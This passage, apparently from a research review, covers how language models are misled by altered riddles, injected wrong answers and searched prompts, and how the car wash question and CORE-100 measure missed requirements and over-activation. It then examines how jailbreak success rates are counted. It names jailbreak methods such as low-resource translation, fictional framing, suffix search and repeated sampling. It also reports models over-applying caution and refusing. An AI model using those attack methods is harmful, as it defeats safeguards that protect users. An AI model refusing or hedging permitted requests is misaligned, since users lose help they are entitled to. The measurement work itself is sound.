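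Models can also hold on to an early mistake through long reasoning. *TuringSpace* (2026) examined 293 failed attempts at interactive visual puzzles by three models that reason at length. The models formed the wrong belief in the first steps and switched to the right one in only 6.5% of attempts, almost always after the screen showed that the puzzle could no longer be solved. The analysis covers only failures, so it leaves out cases in which a model corrected an early mistake by reasoning and then succeeded.

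### Ambiguous wording and typing errors

A sceptic could say that models are being helpful when they answer the original puzzle instead of the altered one. A prompt that differs from a famous puzzle by one word may well contain a mistake, and if most people who type it meant the original, that answer would serve most of them. Some altered puzzles are also unclear in themselves.

This objection is a fair one for some items. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues altered a puzzle about three ants on the corners of a triangle so that the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction". In their answer key, the ants can't collide because they all go the same way. But a random pick needs more than one option, so the wording looks like a mistake. One model's response explicitly treated the phrase as a random choice of direction and gave the answer to the original puzzle, which is reasonable. In another of their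 variants, a dog crosses a river in heavy rain without getting its fur wet, and the answer is that the dog is bald. That answer is a trick, so the item hardly tests whether a model can read plainly. cpldcpu also concedes that an altered version of the surprise hanging paradox leaves "some room for interpretation".

The objection is weaker against *The Riddle Riddle*. A cowboy who arrives on Friday and leaves on Monday doesn't look like a mistake, and most people had no trouble with the altered riddles. Fascendini and colleagues had planned to accept one answer per riddle but found that some riddles had other valid solutions, so they scored the answers twice, once strictly and once accepting the alternatives. The lenient scoring accepts the horse's name as an answer to the altered cowboy riddle, since a horse called Sunday can leave on a Monday. The 50.7% comes from the lenient scoring, and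 strict scoring gave the same pattern.

The memory check can't rule out that a model suspected a typing error, because it would have to remember the original riddle to suspect one. The test format may also have lowered the models' scores. Models had to give one definitive answer and one sentence of explanation, which left little room to answer the question as written and add what the answer would be if the user had meant the famous version.

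Jang and colleagues tested the typing-error explanation more directly. They had noticed that reasoning models often assume a typo or a mistranslation, which they call input distrust. So they told Qwen3-32B that the problem contained no typing errors and that it must follow the instructions as given. Across three wordings of this hint, accuracy on the altered AIME questions rose from 29.6% to between 36.0% and 42.7%. Input distrust therefore accounts for part of the failure. Even with the best hint, the model scored about the same as it had with reasoning off and no hint (43.4%).

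Some wrong answers can't be explained as the model correcting a presumed typo. In a well-known riddle, a prisoner must choose between deadly rooms, and the safe one holds lions that haven't eaten for years and must be dead. *Phantom Recall* includes a version in which the lions have gone three days without food. One model still chose the lions. Its response repeated the new number and justified the choice with the false claim that the lions would be dead or too weak to be dangerous. That claim would have been unnecessary if the model had treated "days" as a typo for "years".

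### Irrelevant facts and suggested answers

Altered riddles keep the cue and change the fact that should decide the answer. A writer can also keep the original question and add a cue, such as an irrelevant number or someone else's wrong answer.

Freeman, Culp and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier Language Models Are Not Robust to Adversarial Arithmetic*, built word problems with irrelevant numbers. A model wrote short stories, and the researchers added quantities of objects to the sentences, so that a man who went to the shop went there carrying three potatoes. The question asked for the sum of two of the quantities. Problems with extra objects were typically harder than those with only the two relevant ones. A model might have learned that every number in a word problem matters, which is usually true in textbooks. But problems also got harder when the two relevant sentences were further apart,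 so the extra objects may simply have made the right numbers harder to find.

The main experiment in the same study inserted misleading text into one-digit sums. In the simplest case, the prompt contained the question 2 + 2, a statement that the answer was 5, and an unfinished equation for the model to complete. Other insertions were whole arguments that a second model wrote on request. GPT-4, Claude 2 and Google's PaLM 2 all made mistakes. Claude models were the most resistant, and larger versions of PaLM 2 were not clearly more robust than smaller ones. Getting a model to give a particular wrong answer was almost as easy as getting it to give any wrong answer. The models could plainly add 2 and 2, so the errors show that the inserted text could make them fail at sums they were able to do.

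Some of these prompts are ambiguous. One version defines Z as 2 + 2, repeats that Z is 10, and then asks for Z. A model that answers 10 is following one of two contradictory statements. The right answer is much clearer when the prompt ends by asking for 2 + 2. The researchers used both endings and found that the same change of ending could make one attack succeed and another fail.

The researchers also wrote several attacks by hand and tried each on 100 random addition problems. All of them worked almost every time on an ordinary PaLM 2 model. After the researchers trained the model on machine-written attacks, every hand-written attack became less effective except a philosophical argument for the wrong sum, although the model had not been trained on any of them. Very few copies of a false equation were enough to mislead the ordinary model, but it took thousands to mislead the trained one.

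After about 1,000 steps of this training, the model became much worse at copying short strings and equations from its prompt, whether the equations were true or false. Its scores on some unrelated tasks also fell. Training a model to rely less on its prompt for sums may also make it rely less on the prompt when it should repeat the text. These results date from 2023 and are weak evidence of how today's models handle one-digit sums, but the trade-off between resisting misleading text and using the prompt is still relevant.

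A model may be more likely to follow a suggestion that seems to come from an expert. Some of the longer questions in *BrainBench* include expert-sounding advice with a flaw that the model has to spot among plausible details. These questions also contain an ordinary trap, so the advice may not be what caused a wrong answer. To find out, a researcher would need to compare answers to the same question with the advice, without it, and with the same advice from a non-expert. Tang reports that GPT-4o got 80% right in a category built around framing and anchoring, where the wording pulls the reader towards a wrong answer, but none right in a category where a short distance wrongly suggested walking. Each category has few questions, so this is only a hint that a strong everyday association can mislead a model more than a suggestion in the prompt can.

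### Plain instructions and searched text

A person can also directly instruct a model to answer badly. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) compared plain instructions, such as always picking the first answer, with readable text seemingly unrelated to the task. They found this text with an automated search, in which a model proposed 24 candidates and a filter removed any that used words related to the task. The search then kept the five most effective candidates and produced 24 variations on them, repeating this selection and variation twice more.

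The table gives the share of responses that met each target for Qwen3.5-27B, the largest of the four models tested. The first three rows show results from multiple-choice tests, and the others use GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems.

| Target | Plain instruction | Searched text |
|---|---|---|
| Option A, on GPQA | 92.2% | 99.7% |
| Option A, on OpenBookQA | 89.9% | 99.9% |
| Option A, on MMLU-Pro | 89.0% | 99.0% |
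| An even number | 89.5% | 68.9% |
| A prime number | 65.7% | 15.4% |
| A number below 10 | 78.0% | 18.3% |

Searched text was better than plain instructions at making the model choose option A, but much worse at controlling the numbers. Results for the smaller models were mixed. On OpenBookQA, OLMo-3-7B chose option A 24.4% of the time with plain instructions and 73.7% of the time with searched text, but on GPQA the two methods were about equal.

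The search had a large advantage because it could use labelled examples to select the best of roughly 96 candidates, while each plain instruction was a single untuned sentence. Even so, the search may not have steered the arithmetic answers towards primes at all. With searched text, all four models gave prime numbers between 14.4% and 15.4% of the time, despite their very different abilities. Rates that similar could reflect how often answers to these problems are prime.

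For the option A target, the researchers asked for prompts on themes of being first, so the text hinted at the behaviour they wanted even though it had nothing to do with the questions. When they replaced it with mostly meaningless strings, Qwen3.5-27B's rate of choosing option A on GPQA fell from 99.7% to 56.7%, so much of the text's effect evidently depended on its meaning. Meaning mattered less for raising accuracy on GPQA, where the meaningless strings did about as well as readable text.

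Batorski and colleagues found that prompts a search had picked to raise OLMo-3-7B's accuracy on one test seldom worked on other tests or models. On GSM8K, the model scored 89.7% with a prompt found on that test but 14.2% with one found on medical questions. The prompts carried over reasonably well only between two sets of mathematics problems, and even then mainly for the model used in the search.

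## The car wash question and other unstated requirements

Altered riddles mislead models through their famous wording, but ordinary requests for advice can also expose shortcuts. In February 2026, a Mastodon user told Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, then asked, "Should I walk or drive?" All four recommended walking. The short distance is a cue to walk, but the car has to be at the car wash. The question never states this requirement because most people would take it for granted. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) reports that the post later drew 943 comments on Hacker News, a technology forum.

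### The test on 53 models

Within days, Opper, a company that runs a gateway to many developers' models, asked 53 of those models the question. Each model received no other instructions and had to choose "drive" or "walk" and give its reasoning. Wunderlich reports in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* that, on a single run, 42 models chose walking and 11 driving.

Opper then ran the question ten more times on each model. Only five models chose driving every time: Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three of Google's models (Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and the older Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite). Another 15 gave mixed answers, and 33 never chose driving, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Ten runs are enough to reveal a lucky guess but not to establish reliability, since a model that is right 90% of the time has a 35% chance of getting all ten right.

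Some right answers came with bad reasons. In the single run, Perplexity's Sonar chose driving because walking burns calories, and producing the food to replace them supposedly pollutes more than driving 50 metres. In the next ten runs, it gave the same argument but chose walking every time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the opposite mistake in one response, where it mentioned that the car might have to go into the car wash but still recommended walking.

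### Whether the question is ambiguous

Opper also asked 10,000 people the same question, with the same two options, through Rapidata, a company that collects human feedback. Of these, 71.5% chose driving, about the same as GPT-5, which did so in seven of its ten runs. Careless answers could explain some of the other 28.5%, but probably not all. For them to explain all of it, 57% of the participants would have to have picked at random while everyone else chose driving.

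Some people blamed the question. IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* quotes one who called it a "stupid and unclear example". The question doesn't say where the car is, and offering walking as an option suggests that it could work. Claude Opus 4.5 suggested walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it, which would be good advice if the car were already there. In normal use, a model could ask where the car is, though Chris Hay, a scientist at IBM, thought that constant questions would soon annoy people. Opper's two-option format didn't let models ask questions.

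Jo's experiments suggest that uncertainty about the car's location was not the main problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recommended driving in only 6 of 20 runs even when the prompt included a profile of the user, who was at home with her car in the driveway. The explanations in the Opper test also suggest this, because models that chose walking mostly cited the short distance, fuel and the environment, and did not argue that the car might already be at the car wash.

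Hay also said the models that failed were typically small or had reasoning switched off. Some results fit this. Grok-4-1 chose driving in eight of ten runs with reasoning on and in none with it off. But Sonar Reasoning Pro never chose driving, and Kimi K2 Thinking did so only twice.

### How the answer changes with distance

*The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that even a right answer to the car wash question is weak evidence that a model has considered the unstated requirement. A model may answer "drive" because the car has to be there, or because it tends to recommend driving. To tell these apart, a researcher has to remove the requirement, for example by sending the person to the car wash to buy a gift card. A model that takes the requirement into account should then recommend walking.

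Li and colleagues first studied seven open models, whose internal probabilities researchers can read directly. After each question, they added a marker for the final answer and compared the probabilities of the two possible words:

*s* = log *p*(walk) − log *p*(drive)

The score is positive when the model favours walking and negative when it favours driving. They calculated it at 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, once for a trip to the car wash and once for a trip to a coffee shop, which does not require a car. If the need for the car determined the answer, the car wash score would be negative at every distance. If it were only one of several influences, the car wash curve would resemble the coffee shop curve but be lower.

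The second pattern fits six of the seven models well. For Qwen3-32B at 10 metres, the score was +8.4 for the coffee shop and +4.9 for the car wash. The requirement moved the model towards driving, but the odds were still about 130 to 1 in favour of walking. Both scores fell as the distance grew. The model first favoured driving at 5 kilometres for coffee and at 2 kilometres for the car wash, so it would have recommended walking one kilometre to get a car washed. The other five models switched to driving to the car wash between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. Li and colleagues found similar curves for trips to fill a car with petrol and to replace a flat tyre.

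The paper describes the effect of the requirement as a roughly constant shift, which is only loosely true. For Qwen3-8B, the gap between the curves was 8.8 at 10 metres but averaged 4.9 over all distances. The high correlations between the curves, at least 0.80 in every case, are unsurprising because any two curves that fall with distance tend to correlate. The car wash scores are better evidence because they started well above zero and changed sign with distance.

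The result for the seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, is harder to interpret. It correctly favoured driving to the car wash at every distance. Li and colleagues attribute this to a weak preference for walking in general, since its coffee shop score was only +0.9 at 10 metres and a small shift was enough to make it negative. They also note that its car wash score kept falling with distance, whereas the score should stay flat if the requirement settled the decision. But a model could treat the requirement as decisive and still favour driving more strongly as the distance grows, so the slope alone does not show that the model reached the right answer by luck.

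GPT-OSS-120B's result also suggests that the method may not predict what a model says in ordinary use. In the Opper test, which asked for written reasoning, the model chose driving only once in ten runs. Li and colleagues measured the probabilities before the model had generated any text, and its answer may change once it has reasoned about the question. The two tests also used different wording and distances.

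The unstated requirement does sometimes determine the model's choice. In another set of questions, a person had bought something too large to carry, and the distance home varied. Four of six models chose the workable option at every distance, although how strongly they preferred it still varied with distance.

### A test with 500 prompts

To find out how common the problem is, Li and colleagues wrote HOB, the Heuristic Override Benchmark, a set of 500 everyday questions. In 142 of them, an unstated requirement rules out the option that a cue suggests. They sorted the requirements into five kinds:

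- Presence: an object has to be at the destination, like the car at the car wash.
- Capability: the chosen means has to be able to do the job, which rules out carrying a sofa home on foot.
- Validity: a precondition has to hold, such as having no flat tyre before driving.
- Scope: the place has to offer the service, and a petrol station may not repair tyres.
- Procedure: a step or a time window matters, such as a shop's opening hours.

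Fourteen models answered each question ten times in their own words, and another model graded the responses. On the 142 questions, the models were right 84.2% of the time on average. They averaged 61.5% when the unstated requirement was presence, and between 81.7% and 93.3% for the other four kinds. Across 19 scenarios with three versions of the same cue, accuracy rose as the cue weakened, from 70.0% with the strongest version to 76.1% and then 84.3% with the weakest.

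The set also includes 141 rewritten questions in which the requirement no longer applies. Eleven of the 14 models did worse on these, which suggests that some had been choosing the cautious option by default, meaning the one that would be right if the requirement applied. But the rewrites differ from the originals in too many other ways to establish this. For example, the original car wash question mentions a road trip the next day, while its rewrite is about a gift card for a friend's birthday. Li and colleagues checked 100 such pairs, and only four were close enough in wording to meet their later standard for matched pairs.

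### Scoring matched pairs

Li and colleagues then built CORE-100, a set of 100 matched pairs. In one pair, changing a single word replaces a couch, which needs a vehicle, with a lamp, which a person can carry. The median pair differs by two words or punctuation marks. They started with 141 candidates and had five people judge each version without seeing its partner. A pair entered the set only if at least four of the five agreed on the best action for each version and two other checkers agreed that only the intended fact had changed. The researchers fixed the selection before testing any model on it.

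Ten models then answered each version seven times, choosing between two labelled options. Let *p*<sub>A</sub> be the share of responses that choose the cautious option when the requirement applies, and *p*<sub>R</sub> the share that choose it when the requirement has been removed. The second number measures over-activation, in which a model applies a requirement where it does not hold. Selectivity is the difference between them:

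*S* = *p*<sub>A</sub> − *p*<sub>R</sub>

A model that always follows the requirement when it applies and ignores it otherwise has a selectivity of 1. One that always chooses the cautious option scores 1 − 1 = 0, even though it gets every trick question right. Balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on the two halves, expresses the same result on a more familiar scale:

½ × (*p*<sub>A</sub> + 1 − *p*<sub>R</sub>) = (1 + *S*) / 2

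Claude Opus 4.6 chose the cautious option in every response when the requirement applied (*p*<sub>A</sub> = 1.00), so a test made up only of trick questions would have given it a perfect score. It also chose that option in 18% of responses when the requirement did not apply (*p*<sub>R</sub> = 0.18). Its selectivity is therefore 1.00 − 0.18 = 0.82, and its balanced accuracy is (1 + 0.82) / 2 = 0.91.

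| | Cautious option when required (*p*<sub>A</sub>) | Cautious option when not required (*p*<sub>R</sub>) | Selectivity (*S*) | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.71 |

A model scores higher on trick questions alone than on balanced accuracy whenever it over-applies requirements more often than it misses them. The gap is half the difference between the two error rates. All ten models had such a gap, and GPT-5.4's was the largest at 11 points. It over-applied requirements in 31% of responses and missed them in 8%.

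Over-activation was also consistent within scenarios. In 19 pairs, Claude Opus 4.6 usually chose the cautious option in both versions. In the other 81, it usually chose that option only in the version that called for it. Random errors would have been spread more evenly across the pairs.

The exact ranking is less certain. Claude Opus 4.6 came first on the trick questions and fourth on balanced accuracy, but the 95% confidence intervals for its selectivity (0.74 to 0.89) and DeepSeek V4 Pro's (0.82 to 0.92) overlap considerably. DeepSeek V4 Pro's lead over the human raters is also well within the margin of error. The human figures are optimistic because the same ratings were used to select the scenarios. The general public might do much worse, given that 28.5% of Rapidata's participants chose to walk to the car wash.

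Balanced accuracy also counts both errors equally, although their consequences can differ. Someone who drives to collect a lamp still gets it home, but someone who walks to the car wash comes back to a dirty car. Claude Opus 4.6 would do better than DeepSeek V4 Pro if missing a requirement were at least ten times as bad as over-applying one. Reporting both error rates lets readers weight the errors themselves. A test of only harmful requests would not detect false refusal, which is another kind of excessive caution.

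### Where models miss the requirement

On CORE-100, as on HOB, most of the requirements the models missed were that something be physically present. Averaged over the ten models, they chose the cautious option 73% of the time in the 16 presence scenarios where it was right, compared with 92% for capability and over 99% for each of the other three kinds of requirement. In one presence scenario, a person needs new tyres fitted at a shop across the street, and the models recommended taking the car only 46% of the time.

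GPT-5.4 chose the cautious option in 47% of responses to the presence scenarios and in all its responses to the other kinds. Llama 4 Scout scored 28% on the presence scenarios. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got every presence question right, and DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.5 each got 96% right. Li and colleagues conclude that leading models "have not solved the car-wash problem". This is true of GPT-5.4 but too broad for the last four models, at least on questions in this format.

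Over-activation was spread more evenly, ranging from 19% in the presence scenarios to 28% in the procedural ones. GPT-5.4 often missed requirements of one kind and over-applied requirements elsewhere, so neither general caution nor a general preference for convenience can explain both kinds of error.

Tang found a similar weakness with questions about returning a rental car across the street and taking a boat to a nearby repair dock. Eight models averaged 40% in this category, tied for the lowest of the 20 categories in *BrainBench*, although the category has only five questions. Across the whole test, the models averaged 66.6% in English and 64.0% in Chinese, so English phrasing is unlikely to be the main cause of the errors.

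Stating the requirement removed most of the misses. When Li and colleagues added a clause saying, for example, that the couch was too heavy to carry, Llama 4 Scout's accuracy where the requirement applied rose from 80% to 97%. An irrelevant clause of similar length about the couch's fabric made almost no difference. The weaker models could evidently use the fact when the prompt included it, but often failed to supply it themselves.

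Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) found in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* that noticing a problem does not always change a model's response either. Each of their 1,145 requests combines something impossible, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, with prices, times and distances that invite a calculation. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, pointed out the problem and declined to plan around it in 54.8% of cases. The researchers selected requests that strong models had failed, so this figure is not an estimate of everyday performance.

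GLM-5.1 noticed the problem early in 44.0% of its responses and carried out the request anyway. Wu and colleagues report that it complied 86.2% of the time after recognising the problem, but their calculation excludes the responses in which it recognised the problem and declined. Including those lowers the figure to about 56%.

For the cases in which four models had noticed the problem but complied anyway, the researchers then asked the models about the underlying fact without the surrounding task. More than 90% of the new responses were correct. The researchers concluded that the models had the knowledge but failed to apply it. This is plausible for the retested cases, but the original responses in those cases had already mentioned the problem. The result is therefore weak evidence about responses that never mentioned it, which made up 59.7% of DeepSeek-R1's responses.

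### Prompts that seemed to fix the problem

If models have the relevant knowledge, better instructions might get them to use it. Jo tested this by asking Claude Sonnet 4.5 about a car wash 100 metres away, with 20 trials under each of six conditions. The main intervention was STAR, a method from job interviews in which the model describes the situation, task, action and result in order.

| Instructions added to the question | Runs recommending driving |
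|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| A role as an expert adviser | 0% |
| Role and user profile | 30% |
| Role and STAR | 85% |
| Role, STAR and user profile | 95% |
| All of these and further context | 100% |

Jo attributes the improvement to the task step. In all 17 successful runs with the role and STAR, the model wrote that the task was to get the car to the car wash. In the three failures, it described the task as getting the person there. Writing down the goal may therefore have added the unstated requirement to the text the model used to choose its answer. An existing tendency towards driving could also have produced both the task description and the answer.

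Jo (2026), in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, found that the STAR method worked much less well inside a real product. With STAR and a short role description, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended driving in all 100 runs of a follow-up check. When STAR was part of an interview-coaching app's prompt of more than 60 lines, the model recommended driving in 0 of 20 runs with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another. Jo blames instructions that encouraged the model to state its conclusion first. In one response, the model began by recommending walking and then correctly explained that the car had to be at the car wash.

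That explanation fits the example but not every failure. With the first profile, none of the 20 responses mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash, so the model was not simply committing to an answer and working out the problem afterwards. The long prompt also differed from the short one in many other ways. To isolate the cause, Jo would have needed to remove only the instructions to put the conclusion first.

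Neither study included a version of the question in which walking was the right answer, so STAR may have made the model notice what the errand required, or it may have made the model recommend driving more often in general. Wu and colleagues' test has the same gap. Three short prefixes, including one telling the model to check whether a task was feasible, raised the scores of both models they tried. But every request in their set is impossible, so a model that objected to everything would score 100%.

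Li and colleagues tested three similar prefixes on both halves of CORE-100. One asked the model to think step by step, one to list the conditions necessary for the goal, and one to break the goal into steps or resources. The third is fairly close to STAR, which they did not test. The three prefixes and four models gave 12 comparisons. After correction for multiple tests, only one showed a significant improvement in selectivity, an increase of 0.04 for DeepSeek R1 when asked to break down the goal. The estimated change in selectivity was negative in six of the 12.

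Asking GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions barely changed its score on questions where the requirement applied, but raised its over-activation by five points. A fourth prefix asked models to imagine that the most prominent resource or place was unavailable. It left DeepSeek R1's score on the trick questions almost unchanged but raised its over-activation by 31 points, which cut its selectivity from 0.84 to 0.53.

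The instruction to list conditions had looked useful on HOB, where Li and colleagues counted a question as correct only if all ten responses were right. With the instruction, GPT-5.4's score over all 500 questions rose from 65.8% to 74.8% and Llama 4 Scout's from 51.2% to 57.8%. Llama's gain was misleading because it came entirely from questions where the requirement had been removed, on which its score rose from 28.4% to 58.2%. On questions where the requirement applied, which the instruction was supposed to help with, its score fell from 66.9% to 57.0%.

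GPT-5.4 improved by more than ten points on both kinds of question, so its gain is harder to dismiss, and paired scoring alone cannot explain why the benefit disappeared on CORE-100. One possible reason is that CORE-100 requires the choice on the first line of the response. A model that does not reason privately first must choose an option before it can list any conditions, which is the order that Jo suspected of undoing STAR. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the two tests differ in several ways and do not attribute the disagreement to any one. Their results are good evidence that these prefixes do not reliably help in this format, but weaker evidence that writing out the requirements first never helps.

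### A grader that enforced the requirement

Many evaluations use a model to grade free-text responses, and researchers often give the grader a note explaining what each question tests. Li and colleagues checked whether such a note could distort the scores. They had GPT-5.4 grade 480 responses from CORE-100 whose choices they already knew. When given only the question, the right answer and the response, the grader graded all 480 correctly.

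In the other condition, the grader also saw a description of the requirement from the first version of the pair, such as that a drive-through requires a vehicle. It still correctly graded all 360 responses to versions where that requirement applied. Of the 120 responses to versions without the requirement, 96 were right, but the grader marked 95 of those wrong. It applied the requirement even though it had been given the right answer, an error similar to the over-activation it was supposed to detect.

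Anyone using this grader would conclude that the models over-applied requirements almost every time. The main CORE-100 results avoid the problem because a simple program reads the chosen option from the first line. HOB used a model to grade free-text responses. Two human checkers agreed with that model less often on questions where the requirement had been removed (75% and 87%) than on the others (89% to 97%), even though its notes included when this had happened. HOB is therefore a less reliable measure of over-activation.

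### Forced choices, model versions and contamination

A choice between two options is easy to score but unlike most conversations, where a model could recommend walking for the gift card and add that the user should drive if the car also needs a wash. Results can also differ between formats. Claude Opus 4.6 got every presence question right on CORE-100 but only 80.6% on HOB, where it answered in its own words. The scenarios and grading differed too, so the format may not be the only reason for the gap.

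The scenarios that passed human checking may also be clearer than the questions people really ask. Judging by its identifier, the car wash scenario was one of 15 candidates that failed validation even after a rewrite. The published reason does not specify which criterion it failed, so this does not show that the original question is ambiguous. People also found some of the scenarios a little artificial. Li and colleagues had planned to require an average naturalness rating of 4 out of 5, but lowered the threshold to 3 after seeing the ratings because 4 would have excluded every scenario that met the other criteria.

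The CORE-100 scores are for model versions available in July 2026, and later versions may behave differently. By July, the car wash question had been circulating for five months. Marina Danilevsky, a research scientist at IBM, said that it no longer worked as a challenge because models had learned it from the internet. Some models may therefore have learned to answer "drive", whether from developers or from training data, without learning to look for unstated requirements in general.

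Matched pairs offer some protection against memorisation, since a model that has memorised "drive" for any question about a car wash will get the gift card version wrong. Memorisation could then raise both *p*<sub>A</sub> and *p*<sub>R</sub>, making over-activation look more common than it was before the question spread. Over-activation was slightly less common in the presence scenarios, which most resemble the famous question, than in the other kinds, which suggests that memorisation was not its main source. Memorisation may still have improved the models' answers where the object did have to be present. If so, their 73% average understates how often they would miss an unfamiliar requirement of the same kind.

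## How attack success is counted

A chat model responds to a jailbreak attempt in free text, so researchers have to decide whether the attempt succeeded. They usually summarise the results as an attack success rate, the share of attempts, or of target requests, that succeed under a stated rule. Two studies of the same jailbreak can correctly calculate very different rates if they use different rules or judges, make different numbers of attempts, or differ in whether they count attempts or requests.

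An attack success rate can differ greatly depending on whether it counts attempts or requests. Suppose a researcher tries 100 harmful requests ten times each and gets 50 successes, spread over 40 of the requests. The rate is 5% per attempt but 40% per request. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that published rates generally count requests, although the term "attack success rate" implies that they count attacks.

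### Missing refusals and useful answers

The simplest rule is keyword matching, which counts a response as a success if it contains none of a list of stock refusal phrases. A stricter rule requires an answer that would help someone carry out the request. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared these rules using eight attacks, three small open models and 50 harmful requests. Translating the requests into low-resource languages, for which little training text exists, ranked first among the eight attacks under keyword matching, with 144 successes in 150 cases (96.0%). It ranked last under an evaluator that scored usefulness, with 4 successes (2.7%).

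The researchers read 50 responses from one model, Vicuna, and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. These responses contain no refusal, but they don't help anyone either.

A third evaluator, a classifier trained on human preferences between responses, gave the translation attacks a success rate of 62.7%. It was not consistently more lenient than the usefulness evaluator, since it counted no successes for an attack based on fictional scenarios, which the usefulness evaluator scored at 37.3%. Without human labels for the individual responses, we can't tell which of the two was wrong more often.

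The choice of requests also matters, because a high success rate is poor evidence that a model is unsafe if many of the requests aren't clearly harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful prompts from an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreaks, in which models had complied with between 31% and 52% of the prompts without any jailbreak. One prompt asked how adult content creators manage their online presence. For the ten prompts about political activities, the researchers judged that complying would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in one case, was borderline in seven and was clearly allowed in two.

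### The StrongREJECT score

The usefulness evaluator follows scoring instructions from Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. They tried to reproduce a reported 43% success rate for a translation attack on GPT-4 and found that the responses were mostly vacuous or incoherent.

In their method, a model reads the request and the response and first decides whether the response is a refusal (*r* = 1 if it is, 0 if not). It then rates how specific (*s*) and how convincing (*c*) the response is, each from 1 to 5. After rescaling the ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is:

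score = (1 − *r*) × (*s* + *c* − 2) / 8

A refusal scores 0, and so does a compliant answer with the lowest rating on both scales. An answer rated 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores 5/8, or 0.625. Nguyen and colleagues counted scores above 0.5 as successes, so the two ratings had to add up to at least 7 out of 10.

Souly and colleagues checked StrongREJECT against human ratings of 1,361 responses. On a scale from 0 to 1, keyword matching overstated success by 0.48 on average, compared with 0.01 for StrongREJECT. When they ranked jailbreaks by success against GPT-3.5 Turbo, StrongREJECT's ranking correlated strongly with the human ranking (0.85), while the ranking from keyword matching correlated negatively (−0.39). HarmBench, a classifier released at about the same time, did nearly as well as StrongREJECT.

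This is partly because jailbreaks often make a model's answers worse. To separate willingness from ability, the researchers applied 37 jailbreaks to harmful requests put to Dolphin, a model without safety training that would have answered anyway. They also applied them to harmless exam questions put to GPT-4o. In both tests, the jailbreaks that were best at preventing refusals tended to lower the quality of the answers. Keyword matching misses this drop in quality because it only detects whether the model refused.

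A specific and convincing answer can still be false, so a high StrongREJECT score doesn't show that the instructions would work. Harassing text, on the other hand, may do harm without giving any useful information. The original evaluator was validated against human ratings, but Nguyen and colleagues gave its instructions to a different model, Qwen3-30B, without separately checking that model's accuracy. Their 2.7% is strong evidence that most of the 96.0% was empty, but not a precise estimate of how often the attack works.

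### Errors by the judge

Even when researchers agree on a rule, the judge applying it makes mistakes. Let *q* be the true success rate, *t* the share of real successes that the judge recognises and *f* the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The expected result for single attempts is:

reported rate = *t* × *q* + *f* × (1 − *q*)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks on two models have the same true success rate, 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. For the first model, the judge correctly flags 76% of successes and wrongly flags 16% of failures, so the reported rate is 46%. For the second, it correctly flags 90% of successes and wrongly flags 30% of failures, so the reported rate is 60%. The second model looks less safe only because the judge makes different errors on its responses.

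In one reported case, the choice of judge reversed which of two models an attack succeeded on more often. The attack's success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet according to a rule-based judge, but 64% on Haiku and 36% on Sonnet according to a judge based on ChatGPT.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automated judges with human labels for 6,642 responses from four open models and found that the judges were close to chance on average. However, the researchers labelled only responses that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out the obvious refusals, so the result doesn't mean that judges are at chance on all responses. It is still worrying, because a reported success rate is the share of responses that a judge flags as harmful.

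The study corrected for false alarms by multiplying each reported success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that people also considered harmful. In one comparison, this correction moved an attack that makes very many attempts from the highest success rate to the lowest. The correction is rough, because a request with several flagged responses is more likely to include a real success than a request with one. For the same reason, the researchers recommend collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first. Using several judges helped less, because they sometimes agreed almost unanimously on a wrong label.

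### The effect of repetition

Many studies count a request as broken if any of several attempts succeeds. If each attempt has the same chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *N* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>

If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of success, an attacker has about an 18% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Over 100 attempts, that chance rises to 1 − 0.98<sup>100</sup>, or about 87%, even though each attempt is still just as likely to fail.

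A judge's errors also accumulate over repeated attempts. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge that mistakes 1% of failed attempts for successes would count about 39.5% of requests as broken after 50 attempts each, even if every attempt had failed.

Comparisons that ignore the number of attempts can be misleading. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a study that reported a success rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for the machine-searched suffixes of Zou and colleagues. The study's own method had 392 responses per request to choose from, compared with one for the suffix attack. An attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt would have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts.

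To measure the effect of repetition alone, they sent the 160 prompts from the earlier comparison to Llama 2 7B unchanged, 50 times each, with a setting that made the responses highly random. At least one attempt succeeded for 83% of the prompts. The best jailbreak in the earlier comparison had scored 88% on the same model, and most of the others scored below 60%. The 83% and 88% figures come from different judges, and many of the prompts were not very harmful, but a new jailbreak should still have to beat plain repetition.

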